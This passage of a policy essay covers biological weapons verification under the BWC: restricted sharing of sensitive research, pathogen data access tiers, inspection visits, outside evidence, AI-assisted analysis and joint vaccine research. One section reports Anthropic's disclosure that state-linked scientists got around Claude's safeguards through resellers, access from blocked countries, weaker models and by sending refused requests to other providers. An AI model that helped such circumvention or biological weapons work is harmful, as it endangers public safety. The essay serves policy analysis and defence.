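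The public paper describes the problem and the fix but leaves out the most sensitive data and code. Microsoft sorted this material into tiers by how dangerous it could be and set up a system for sharing it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Scientists who want access must give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material to everyone once the danger has passed, and another organization will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely.

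This case was much easier than bird flu. The weakness was in software, so computer security practices suited it. A few dozen companies had to act, and they already worked together, whereas the bird flu data was meant for health agencies all over the world. In terms of the rule, Microsoft waited until most of the exposure was over and then gained the benefits of openness. The abstract of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* describes greatly improved detection but not a complete fix, so some risk remains.

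Even so, the experts whom Microsoft consulted disagreed about what to publish. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) summarizes a workshop where James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part in the review, described the process. Reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious had the most influence, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. A biodefense board that required unanimity would have the same problem and withhold more than most of its members thought necessary.

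Reviewers may agree more easily when asked a narrower question. At the same workshop, Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale said that its outside reviewers had agreed fairly easily on how to release a protein model. The company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks and set aside imagined ones. That restriction may exclude the unlikely disasters that matter most to biodefense.

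A government could copy most of Microsoft's scheme for its own results, and the scheme would fit the levels of detail in a declaration. Choosing the gatekeeper would need more thought. A nonprofit is more neutral than a defense ministry, but its committee must still decide whether a scientist at a Chinese or Russian state laboratory is a legitimate user. Choosing foreign members for a review board poses the same dilemma.

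### Restricting a narrow band of pathogen data

The H5N1 and Microsoft decisions each concerned a single finding. But AI models learn from large datasets, which can be dangerous even if no single entry is. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes controls on the data itself. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general idea.

One proposal sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 includes the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The upper levels cover data that links changes in a virus to traits such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity, and level 4 is for data on viruses from families that could cause human pandemics. The main evidence that such controls would matter is that two leading models performed noticeably worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left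 out certain virus data.

Restrictions tighten with each level. At level 1, users would register and the provider would log what they download. Level 2 would add identity checks, and at level 3 someone would have to approve the intended use. At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send in their code, and only results that pass a check could leave. Hospitals and health agencies already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

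An independent board of experts would write the rules, which Bloomfield and colleagues want to be specific enough that two laboratories with similar data would reach the same answer. The rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Scientists would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. The deadline and appeal are meant to address complaints about access to human genetic data, where committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer a request and applicants have almost no way to challenge a refusal.

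These controls would still hinder research. Secure systems with enough computing power for AI are expensive, and small laboratories could not afford their own, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared one. Vaccine research could suffer most. Sofroniew acknowledged that his company's model is less useful to vaccine developers because the company left virus data out of its training.

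Academic promotion is another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that universities promote scientists for releasing data and software openly. It took years to persuade promotion committees to value open software, and few would give credit for a release that most people can't use.

Controls could help some researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues expect common standards to improve the quality of training data. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) writes that American biological data is so scattered and incompatible that it holds back innovation, and proposes managed access as part of the solution.

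The worst time for restrictions would be the start of a pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but somebody has to recognize the outbreak as significant. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a later post on the same blog, examines this problem. Scientists shared the virus's genome on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were producing data that would probably fall under level 3 or 4, and companies were using it to design vaccines. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. An automatic trigger would be safer. For example, the restrictions could be lifted as soon as a health agency confirms that a new virus is spreading between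 people, and the panel could restore them later.

Supporters of the proposal acknowledge that it has limits. It applies only to new data, so everything already online stays there. It assumes that data on a virus's effects is especially important for building dangerous models, but some models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will do. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will protect the wrong data. Other countries with major laboratories would also have to adopt similar rules, or scientists could publish elsewhere.

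A shared research environment could also ease rivals' fear of a private pathogen model. If a government laboratory trained its model on level 4 data there instead of on its own machines, an outside operator would log who used the data and for what. Foreign experts would have more reason to trust that log than one kept by the program itself.

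## Checking declarations through visits and outside data

An outside operator's log covers only the work done on that operator's machines. To check the rest of a government's claims about its biodefense program, foreign experts have to visit or find evidence that the government does not control. The BWC gives them no right to inspect, but some members have invited visitors anyway.

### From invitation to report in Munich

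In a peer review exercise, a state invites foreign experts to examine part of how it carries out the BWC. France held the first in December 2013, when experts from nine countries heard presentations on French laboratory safety and export controls and toured two civilian laboratories. In 2016 Germany held one at a military site, the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, the main center of Germany's medical biodefense work. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London attended as a civil society observer and described the exercise in her paper for SIPRI.

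In May, the German foreign ministry invited all BWC members to a visit in early August. It offered places for ten biologists, called visitors, to examine the institute and for ten monitors to follow the exercise. The hosts encouraged them to first read Germany's latest CBM return, which gave them specific claims to check. The institute had declared 65 staff, 41 of them military. It reported 1,258 square meters of laboratory space at the second of the four containment levels and 67 at the third. It also listed the microbes it studied and 36 recent publications.

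The day before the tour, the hosts explained the rules. Visitors could look at rooms and equipment, and could ask to see documents classified up to the "restricted" level. They could glance through laboratory notebooks but not study or copy them. They could interview staff, who had a legal right to stay silent in certain situations. The escorts would take photographs on request, but the hosts would keep them. Staff decided on access case by case and could refuse it for reasons such as national security, safety or unpublished results. If they refused, they had to explain why and offer an alternative.

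The program lasted two days. The visitors toured the institute and talked to staff on the first afternoon, while the monitors heard about law and policy. The next morning was for the high-containment laboratory, which only two visitors could enter. After a display of the institute's field reconnaissance work, the visitors agreed on an assessment and presented it to everyone. They concluded that the visit provided reassurance that the institute's activities were within the purposes the treaty permits. Germany submitted a paper on the exercise to the BWC review conference that autumn.

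Ten biologists can learn a lot about a site in two days by comparing the laboratories with the declared floor space, asking technicians what machines are for, and noticing when two people describe the same project differently. They cannot establish that nothing else goes on there, and a foreign ministry official told participants at the start that such exercises are no substitute for verification. Participants came from 21 countries, including the United States, Algeria, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, but not from Russia or China.

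### The host's control

By August 2025, 43 countries, fewer than a quarter of the treaty's members, had taken part in six peer review exercises, according to Stiefel and colleagues. The exercises differ too much to compare easily. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands reviewed one another in 2015, first through written questions and then by touring facilities in each country. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) lists improving national implementation, cooperation and confidence in compliance among the aims of Morocco's 2017 exercise. Georgia later opened to visitors a laboratory where Russia had alleged weapons work.

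The main weakness is that the host controls the purpose of the visit, who takes part, what they see and who gets the results. Stiefel and colleagues note that critics have called the exercises largely illusory for this reason. A government with a secret program would invite visitors to a different building. Germany gave up some of this control by inviting every member, but it still chose which of its five declared biodefense facilities to open.

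A host could give visitors more control without much risk. It could let them choose among its declared facilities a week before the visit and publish their findings, including every refusal of access, without its approval. Stiefel and colleagues want a standard method for all exercises and would also test collecting a few samples and records on site.

Visits to computational projects would need different methods. Suppose the country with the vaccine-modelling project invites ten experts to its office, where a dozen people predict how a virus may change. The experts can learn almost nothing from looking around the office, so they choose three dates at random and ask for the model's logs from those days. The team shows them who ran the model, what question they asked and where the review board approved the work. The visitors then compare the logs with the cloud company's bill. If the logs account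 for 400 hours of computing and the bill for 900, the visitors can ask the team to explain the difference.

The visitors would not need to see the ranked list of changes that defeat the vaccine, but at least one of them would need to understand the software. Even if the log were accurate, checking a random sample of it would not reveal a second account with another cloud company.

### What outsiders can find for themselves

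A government has less control over evidence held by suppliers, journals and customs offices than over its own records. In 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with documents showing that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient used to culture microbes, than its hospitals and laboratories could plausibly need. The documents did not prove that Iraq had a weapons program, but they added to the pressure on Iraqi officials, who eventually admitted to one.

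Stiefel and colleagues compiled such evidence. Most of the sources they describe are much better for detecting laboratory work than design work.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses when the work is computational |
|---|---|---|
| Publications and patents | Who works on what, and with whom | Projects that nobody intends to publish |
| Purchasing and trade records | Equipment or materials that don't fit the declared work | Rented servers and ordinary computers, which every office buys |
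| Satellite images | Construction, deliveries, fences, and building features that suggest high containment | A small team in an ordinary office |
| Samples taken on site | Traces of microbes in drains, air vents, freezers and used gloves | Designs that nobody has built |
| Records of AI and DNA companies | What scientists asked a model, and which DNA they ordered | Models and DNA synthesis machines that the government runs itself |

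Satellite images are the easiest of these to obtain without the host's consent. Stiefel and colleagues cite a 2024 Washington Post investigation that used them to show a major expansion at a Russian site once part of the secret Soviet weapons program. Analysts can use such images to decide where to look, but they cannot tell from them whether a new laboratory makes vaccines or weapons.

Trade statistics are less detailed than the import documents that inspectors had in Iraq. Figures reported under the international customs code for growth media, for example, are national totals that don't identify the buyer. A laboratory's own purchasing records are more useful because they cover a single buyer, but outsiders need permission to read them.

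Samples are most useful for checking the step from design to laboratory. A standard PCR test looks for a genetic sequence chosen in advance, so it would probably miss an AI-designed agent nobody had thought to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could find traces of something undeclared, and software could look for signs of engineering. Suppose the vaccine team says it made only harmless fragments. If a swab from an air vent contained a whole viral genome, the team would need to explain it. A clean swab would be weaker evidence, since the team might have built the virus elsewhere.

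Even innocent hosts have reasons to refuse sampling. A swab can reveal a company's unpublished strain, and a blood test for antibodies can reveal a technician's medical history. Visitors could reduce the risk to company secrets by analyzing samples on site and reporting only whether they matched the declaration.

Digital records come closest to showing what modelers do. Software leaves behind dataset versions, log files and records of every request to an outside AI service. An inspector could use these to check whether a team trained its model on the data it declared. However, a government can do secret work on separate machines, just as it can in a separate laboratory.

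### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's six recommendations

Stiefel and colleagues do not argue for a full verification system, which they think may not be feasible in biology. They recommend six smaller steps:

- Agree on which threats the system should detect, and on what legitimate research normally looks like, so that exceptions stand out.
- Test whether AI analysis of public data, such as papers, trade records and satellite images, can detect signs of weapons work.
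- Run trial visits to find out which samples and records are enough to understand a laboratory's work, while protecting its trade secrets.
- Strengthen the CBMs.
- Create a joint assessment of how well each member carries out the treaty, combining self-assessment with outside evaluation, as the World Health Organization does for health emergencies.
- Expand the treaty's secretariat, as a step toward a full organization. The one for chemical weapons is more than 100 times as large.

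The trial visits seem the most valuable because nobody knows how much access is enough. Universities and companies could host the first visits without waiting for a treaty meeting. If the visits included a few purely computational groups, inspectors could also find out whether they can learn anything useful from a log.

Some experts told Stiefel and colleagues that the first step could backfire, because a detailed description of a modern weapons program could serve as a guide to building one or as a list of things to avoid when hiding one. Governments' own descriptions are often classified, which makes it even harder to agree on a description.

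The joint assessment would examine whether a country has the laws and plans to prevent biological weapons on its territory. This is somewhat different from what a rival wants to know, which is whether the country has a secret military weapons program. A country could have excellent laws and still run such a program in violation of them.

### Grades instead of verdicts

Two other proposals would avoid a yes-or-no judgment on compliance, partly because governments treat a "no" as an accusation. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, grade individual facilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative published their paper, but the framework is their own. Assessors would score a facility from 1 to 4 on each of four indicators: technical risk, such as holding dangerous agents without a good reason; oversight by its leaders; negligence, such as missing safety plans; and transparency. The average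 puts it in one of four tiers:

- Tier 1 facilities have strong oversight, are open about their work and follow safety rules strictly.
- Tier 2 facilities are probably peaceful but fall short of accepted standards.
- Tier 3 facilities clearly break safety norms, conceal or poorly document research, or do things they cannot explain.
- Tier 4 facilities show strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could justify a formal investigation.

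Bijl and colleagues would infer risk from missing safeguards because nobody can observe intent directly. This should identify careless laboratories more reliably than competent weapons programs, which have good reason to train their staff and write good safety plans. Suppose a facility holds dangerous agents and refuses all visitors, so it scores 4 for both technical risk and transparency, but it scores 1 on the other two indicators. Its average is 2.5, halfway between "probably peaceful" and "clear violations". Assessors should therefore report the four scores separately, or look more closely at any facility that scores 4 for transparency, whatever its average.

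Bijl and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Governments may see the audits as espionage. They would also have to agree on what counts as negligence, given that poorer countries have fewer resources. The BWC has no trained auditors. Combining safety with security makes it easier to start a conversation but can blur the line between an accident and a violation.

The second proposal is to grade whole countries. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a report for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) treat verification as a continuous process of judging how well a country meets agreed requirements. They would combine its CBM returns with its reports to the World Health Organization and the UN Security Council, and with public data. If questions arose from this evidence, closer checks such as visits would follow. Their scale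 runs from "fully compliant" to "incomplete compliance", meaning that the country has not reported at all. A country that stayed at "unsatisfactory" for more than five years despite help might get an in-depth review and visits.

This would help countries that fall short because they lack money or staff, which is one of its purposes, but it would do less to expose a country that lies. Russia, which has never missed a return, would start ahead of dozens of countries that have never filed and probably have nothing to hide. Zakaria and Naik say that the scale cannot establish a violation. In their scheme, that would require investigating an outbreak, and a secret program would not cause an outbreak if its agents never escaped or existed only on a computer.

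Their advice on where to look is more useful for AI. They warn against concentrating on laboratories at the highest containment level, because a weapon could also come from a network of small laboratories with AI design tools and benchtop DNA synthesizers. They would replace fixed lists of pathogens with broader warning signs, such as unusual purchases or a sudden expansion of countermeasures, though the latter would also flag the vaccine project.

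### AI as an analyst

AI can read every paper, patent and shipping record that might matter, which no secretariat could do. Both the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Science Council would use it to learn what ordinary research looks like and flag whatever doesn't fit. For example, a model might flag a laboratory that publishes only on crop diseases but has begun to buy equipment for making aerosols.

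False alarms would be a serious problem because weapons programs are so rare. Suppose 20,000 laboratories do relevant work and ten of them hide a weapons project (these numbers are invented). An AI system flags nine of the ten but also 1% of the innocent laboratories, or about 200. Only about one flag in 23 would be correct. Even if the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent laboratories, more than two-thirds of its flags would be mistakes. Analysts could use such a system to decide which laboratories to ask about, but a government that treated each flag as proof of a weapons project would make about 200 false accusations at the 1% error rate.

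The developers would also have few examples to learn from. Historians know of only a handful of state bioweapons programs in any detail, and most predate modern biology, let alone biological design tools. A state that knew what the system looked for could make a weapons laboratory look legitimate. Keeping the method secret would make this harder, but would also give other countries less reason to believe the results.

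In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by building an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The offer was notable because the United States had rejected the inspection protocol in 2001, but Trump did not explain what data the system would use or who would run it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's account of the BWC working group's August 2026 session doesn't mention the system. Neither does Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, which lists the main proposals before the group in December. Washington may have developed the idea further, but it has not become a prominent part of the talks.

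Trust would be the hardest part to build. China is unlikely to accept an accusation based on a model that an American agency trained on data it won't release. Governments would be more likely to trust a system if its developers published the software and the data, so that several countries could run it and get the same result. The system would also need to examine American laboratories as closely as everyone else's. Public data would be a sensible starting point because no government has to hand over secrets, but the system would have the same gaps as that data, including weak coverage of computational work.

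### What AI companies can see

When scientists use a commercial AI model, the company may have a record of their questions. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used its model Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private company.

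In the first case, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application seemed to come from civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator returned within days and began sending other companies' models the requests that Claude refused.

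In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used the company's weakest models, which mostly helped with clerical tasks and data analysis. The third case involved a reseller with more than a dozen customers. One of them used a more capable model, which took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The safeguards allowed this because the proposal was about weakening a virus.

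The other two cases involved toxins, and both researchers described mainly medical goals. One built a catalog of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones, as part of a state-supported program. The other redesigned several toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic could not establish what any of this work was for. It says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and withholds their names, institutions and countries. The company faces the same ambiguity as a rival government, and the scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of people who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet program, believed their research was basic or defensive. Even a complete record of their questions would not have revealed a plan their superiors kept from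 them.

The scientists' secrecy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone in a blocked country would need the false identities and hidden connections they used to access Claude at all, even for research on crop yields. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, though a scientist might also be vague to protect a discovery from competitors.

Outside experts who read the findings before publication drew stronger conclusions. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the research in the first case "was meant to be weaponised". Weber may have had other information about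 the countries involved, but the published evidence is not enough to support his claim.

The cases are better evidence that state-linked scientists want these models and will make some effort to get them. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. The company did not report a similar search of American or European laboratories, so readers cannot tell whether the pattern is unusual.

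Company records could fill part of the gap that satellites and samples leave for the BWC, but each company has records only of its own customers. The platform in the first case used a service that did not retain data, and someone who runs an open model on their own machine leaves no record with any company. Anthropic shared some findings with authorities and other AI developers, while most treaty members could read only an anonymous summary. A rival of the United States might reasonably see the company as a source of intelligence for Washington.

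Records would build more trust if a government volunteered them. The vaccine team's ministry could ask its AI provider to tell visiting experts how many people used the model last year and whether the provider's records match the team's log. The provider would not have to reveal the questions users asked. This would also help AI companies, which need ways to tell legitimate laboratories from others. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that safe access will require evidence about users and their institutions, and enough retained data to identify misuse.

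### The working group in Geneva

The BWC's members would have to agree to a common system for visits or outside data. In December 2022 their ninth review conference set up a working group to identify measures for strengthening the treaty, including legally binding ones. This reopened the subject of verification after formal efforts had mostly stalled for two decades. The group's mandate also covers CBMs, scientific developments, national laws, international cooperation, help for countries that suffer an attack, and the treaty's institutions and finances.

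The proposal for a body to assess new science and technology has made the most progress. In August 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, smaller groups of delegates moved closer to agreement on when the body would report and to whom. It could help with inspections indirectly by advising on which AI tools matter and what legitimate use of them looks like. The members are also discussing how to improve international cooperation and assistance, and how to move toward stronger compliance and verification.

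Trade is one of the main obstacles. Some governments want easier access to biological materials, equipment and expertise for peaceful purposes, as the treaty promises. Others insist on their right to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons. This dispute has little to do with visits or declarations, but it can hold up everything else because the group is trying to reach consensus on one report covering all its subjects. Members also disagree about verification itself. Some want a binding system, and others prefer to add practical measures one at a time.

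The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026 without an agreed report. Guterres urged the delegates to reach consensus that week so that the review conference could take up their recommendations in 2027. He also noted that the convention lacks a permanent body to assess science and a dedicated mechanism for cooperation, The Brussels Times reported. The current talks could produce both. The delegates were still discussing a path toward verification, so peer review exercises will remain voluntary for some years even if the conference adopts every proposal before it.

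## Joint countermeasure research

A government can let foreign experts see more than they would on a two-day visit by inviting them to work with its scientists on a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test.

The visitors to Munich in 2016 could only glance through laboratory notebooks, whereas a colleague on a joint project would write in them. In the vaccine-modelling example, a foreign scientist who spent a year with the team would learn which questions it asks the model, why it tests some designs and drops others, and who else wants the results. They might also notice if two of the best modellers left for a job that nobody would describe. A written declaration contains nothing like this, and a team would find it hard to deceive a colleague for a year.

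However, like a visitor, the colleague would learn of a second program in another city only by accident.

### Vaccines for Peace

Erhard Geissler, an East German geneticist, proposed this kind of contact near the end of the Cold War. In *How to Prevent a Biological Arms Race*, Geissler (1990) suggested that scientists make long working visits to laboratories whose research bears on the BWC. In *Vaccines for Peace*, Geissler (1992) proposed a full program, run by the World Health Organization (WHO), to openly develop and produce vaccines against "dual-threat" agents, which cause natural disease but could also serve as weapons. The scientists would come from developing countries that had joined the treaty and from the former Soviet Union, which would also supply laboratories.

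Under the plan, poorer countries would get vaccines, Soviet scientists would get civilian work, and other governments would know what those scientists were doing. The proposal attracted serious attention, including SIPRI's 21-chapter book *Control of Dual-threat Agents* (1994). Sergey Netesov of Vector, a Siberian virology center that had been part of the Soviet weapons program, wrote one of the chapters.

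*The “Vaccines for Peace” Program*, a response in the journal that had published the proposal, questioned whether the original plan would strengthen the BWC. The plan's supporters later issued a mission statement for *ProCEID*, a program to control emerging infectious diseases. Neither version appears to have produced a vaccine. Geissler's plan required a health agency to take on a disarmament task and many governments to commit money and laboratories at about the same time. The American and Russian collaboration that followed was easier to start because one government paid most of the direct costs and the first projects were small.

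### American and Russian scientists

Russia inherited most of the Soviet weapons program's roughly 50 institutes but could not afford them. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, states that the annual budget of one leading institute, at Obolensk near Moscow, fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999. Senior scientists told the auditors they earned $40 to $80 a month. US officials feared that the scientists would sell their skills to Iran or to terrorists, so in 1994 the United States began funding civilian research, partly through a science center in Moscow it had set up with Russia, Japan and the European Union.

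By 1997 the National Academy of Sciences had started six pilot projects at Vector and Obolensk, on subjects such as hepatitis C and tuberculosis, with about $420,000 for the Russian institutes. Netesov led one of the projects. That year the Academy proposed a larger program on dangerous pathogens, costing the United States $38.5 million over five years. It wanted only projects that interested both countries, and expected each side to contribute ideas as well as money or equipment. The two sides would agree in advance which activities were legitimate for each project, and would publish the results where possible but protect sensitive findings. The Academy also wanted each side to show good faith without waiting to be asked.

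By the end of 1999 the US programs had paid more than 2,200 people from the former weapons complex, including at least 745 senior weapons scientists. American officials had gained some access to more than 30 of the nonmilitary institutes. They had few other means of access, because Russia had halted mutual inspections with the United States and Britain in 1994. In January 2000 the Defense Department told Congress that the access they had gained gave it "high confidence" that institutes such as Vector and Obolensk were not doing offensive work.

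The reported confidence is the best evidence that joint research can reassure a rival, but the department that reported it was also paying for some of the research. Contact was also limited, with American collaborators typically meeting the Russian project managers at least once a year and otherwise keeping in touch by email. The Defense Department wanted American scientists to work beside the Russians on the most sensitive projects, at about $250,000 a year each, but by April 2000 Russia had not agreed. The confidence extended only to places that Americans had visited. At least four military institutes stayed closed, and Washington still doubted that Russia as a whole was complying with the treaty.

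The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) estimates that the two countries had invested more than $1 billion in joint biology since the mid-1990s. It concludes that working together had "at times" dramatically reduced suspicion about previously closed laboratories. The scientists who reached this conclusion came from both countries and wanted the work to continue. But the collaboration had already shrunk. Joint smallpox research at Vector ended in 2007 after years of trouble with approvals, payments and the exchange of materials. State Department support for joint biosecurity work in Russia fell from about $20 million in 2006 to less than $1 million a year by 2012, according to the Council's figures. By then, Russia was withdrawing from the Pentagon's program and the Moscow science center.

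In 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of violating the BWC through US-supported public health laboratories there. *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Russia used the treaty's formal consultation procedure, which members had used only once before, and then its complaint procedure, which none had ever used. Ukraine and the United States answered that their partnership was legitimate and that they had documented it publicly for years. Years of joint work with Americans had not stopped Moscow from making the accusation, whether or not officials there believed it. Joint research may reassure the partners, but a hostile outsider can still present it as a conspiracy.

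### Threat assessment among allies

Under Tucker's plan for joint threat assessment, the United States would have shared the work most likely to arouse suspicion with countries it already trusted. At the time, it did some research with allies, but only case by case. Tucker thought a formal system with effective oversight would show that Washington was not acting alone in secret. Russia could contribute former weapons scientists and a different collection of pathogen strains, but it would first have to share its modified anthrax strain and open its military laboratories.

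The allies do not appear to have built such a system. It would have made secret work harder to hide, since a French or Swedish scientist could object and go home. But allies can also keep each other's secrets, as in the wartime rinderpest project with Canada, which was part of an American weapons program. A Canadian scientist's presence in a laboratory would therefore give Moscow no particular reason to trust it.

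### The nearest models today

The largest working example of joint vaccine development is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), founded in 2017. Governments and foundations fund it, and it pays companies and universities to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases. Its main goal, the 100 Days Mission, is to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The G7 and G20 have endorsed this goal, and CEPI (2024) applies it to natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks.

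Some of CEPI's money comes from unusual sources. VaccineNation's *IFFIm* reports that CEPI has received about $272 million through a facility that issues bonds to pay for vaccination. In 2023 Canada gave CEPI CAD 1 million, with the country's weapons threat reduction program supporting CEPI's biosecurity work, according to VaccineNation's *CEPI and Global Affairs Canada collaborate on biosecurity*. Though small, the grant shows that a government can treat a vaccine coalition as part of its arms control policy. CEPI accepts responsibility for the safety and security of the research it funds, which gives it some control over the laboratories it pays but none over a government's own biodefense program.

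CEPI has recently built closer ties with defense ministries. *New models of health-defence collaboration* (Hebbeler, Cameron and Zakaria) describes an exercise that CEPI held in Malaysia in June 2026 with RAND and Brown University. Senior health and defense officials from four continents responded to a fictional outbreak of unknown origin, which began on a docked naval ship and at a music festival in the same port. The officials gave top priority to coordinated, lasting investment in countermeasure research. They also wanted governments to remove barriers to sharing staff, supplies and data before a crisis. The organizers plan to publish a list of capabilities that the health and defense sectors should develop together.

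Hebbeler and colleagues expect more cooperation because the 100 Days Mission focuses on general capabilities. When governments worked from lists of priority pathogens, health and defense ministries could disagree about which pathogens to include. But the article appeared during a NATO summit and offers recommendations to alliances like NATO, so Russian officials might conclude that the mission is becoming a Western defense project.

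The National Academies are preparing a workshop and a longer study on AI-designed agents. Their committee will look at how AI could speed up countermeasures, which threats could overwhelm current methods, and where oversight is missing. The project has a nonprofit sponsor but is still "in formation". It will produce only advice, but the international workshop could be a good place to draft rules for a research consortium.

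### A duty to cooperate, and no obvious host

Article X of the BWC already commits members to the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. Members that are able must also help develop ways to prevent disease. The Soviet bloc introduced the idea during the 1971 negotiations, in language much like that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join.

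Shearer and colleagues explain that nobody has defined how much cooperation is enough. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela argue that American sanctions violate Article X by keeping out medical supplies. The countries they criticize reply that they cooperate extensively and do not block legitimate trade. Since 2011 members have been invited to report every two years on their cooperation, but only 12 countries and the European Union had done so by 2024. The treaty's secretariat runs a database of offers and requests for help. Anyone can read the offers, but only members can read the requests, partly because a request reveals what a country lacks.

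Canada and the Philippines have proposed a 20-member steering group, with a voluntary trust fund and extra secretariat staff, to organize this help. Member states failed to agree on the proposal in December 2024, despite broad support. The fund could pay for joint countermeasure projects, but most of the debate has been about help for poorer countries. A project would serve both purposes if it gave people from those countries jobs in the laboratory and gave the countries a right to make the vaccine.

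Geissler's choice of the WHO as host is now much less attractive. The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the organization, and it left a year later. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, warns that without American leadership and money the WHO may be poorly prepared to watch for new or modified pathogens, and that states suspected of having weapons programs could gain influence over it. A consortium that needed the United States as a member would probably have to be hosted elsewhere, perhaps alongside CEPI or under a separate agreement.

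### Rules for a consortium

The choice of members determines whom the work can reassure. An allies-only group can share more and is quicker to set up. A group that includes rivals can reassure the most suspicious governments, but it will have to stick to work that the other members are willing to show them. One solution is for all members to work on naturally occurring diseases while a smaller group of allies handles anything that reveals a weakness. The smaller group should declare its existence and purpose, because otherwise the open projects will look like a cover for it.

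Members then have to decide what to pool. Laboratory results on licensed vaccines, safety data and manufacturing methods are useful to everybody and fairly safe to share. AI models are harder to share because a member that downloads one can keep it. Instead of allowing downloads, the consortium could run the models in a shared research environment, with tiered access for sensitive data and a log that every partner can read. In the vaccine example, members could use the consortium's model to compare possible new vaccines, while the ranked list of changes that defeat the current vaccine would stay with the review board at home.

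The National Academy of Sciences wanted the participating institutions to share ownership of the results on fair terms. The right to manufacture the product reassures governments more than the patent does. If one government can withhold the vaccine in a crisis, the others have helped to build something that protects only their rival. The founding agreement should therefore let every member manufacture the product and let nonmembers buy it. Participants in the CEPI exercise similarly called fairness a precondition and asked for vaccines that need only one dose and little refrigeration.

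Partners need to know which countermeasures have failed so that they don't repeat the work, but a list of drugs that an agent resists would be useful to an attacker. Most drugs fail for less sensitive reasons, such as toxicity, breakdown in storage or high manufacturing cost, and members can share those results freely. When a drug fails because the agent resists it, the consortium could tell all members that the candidate has failed but restrict access to the reason until a better drug exists.

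There must also be a way to expel a member. If expulsion requires consensus, the accused country can block it, and if it requires only a simple majority, the larger bloc can use it against rivals. A two-thirds vote that excludes the accused seems reasonable. Before that, a member that refuses to answer questions about its laboratories could be suspended. The rules should say that an expelled member loses access to the shared models and materials but may still buy the vaccine, since its population poses no threat.

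A research consortium's richest member can do as much damage by leaving as by cheating. In January 2026, Health Policy Watch reported that the United States had frozen its funds for Gavi, the global vaccine alliance, until Gavi agreed to a plan to phase out the preservative thimerosal. A consortium could reduce this risk by limiting the share of its budget that comes from any one country and asking for several years' funding in advance.

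### Are broad-spectrum drugs less alarming?

A broad-spectrum drug works against many agents, and a vaccine platform is a standard method that manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new agent. Tucker recommended both as alternatives to making novel agents, and called them "unequivocally defensive". A government that develops a vaccine against one rare agent may expect an attack with it, or may be planning one. Developing a broad-spectrum drug doesn't suggest either, and scientists can usually do it without making anything more dangerous than what already exists.

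| | Vaccine against one agent | Broad-spectrum drug | Rapid vaccine platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the research call for a more harmful agent? | Sometimes, to test whether the vaccine will keep working | Rarely | No, since developers can practice on ordinary viruses |
| Does it suggest which agent the government has in mind? | Yes | Hardly | No |
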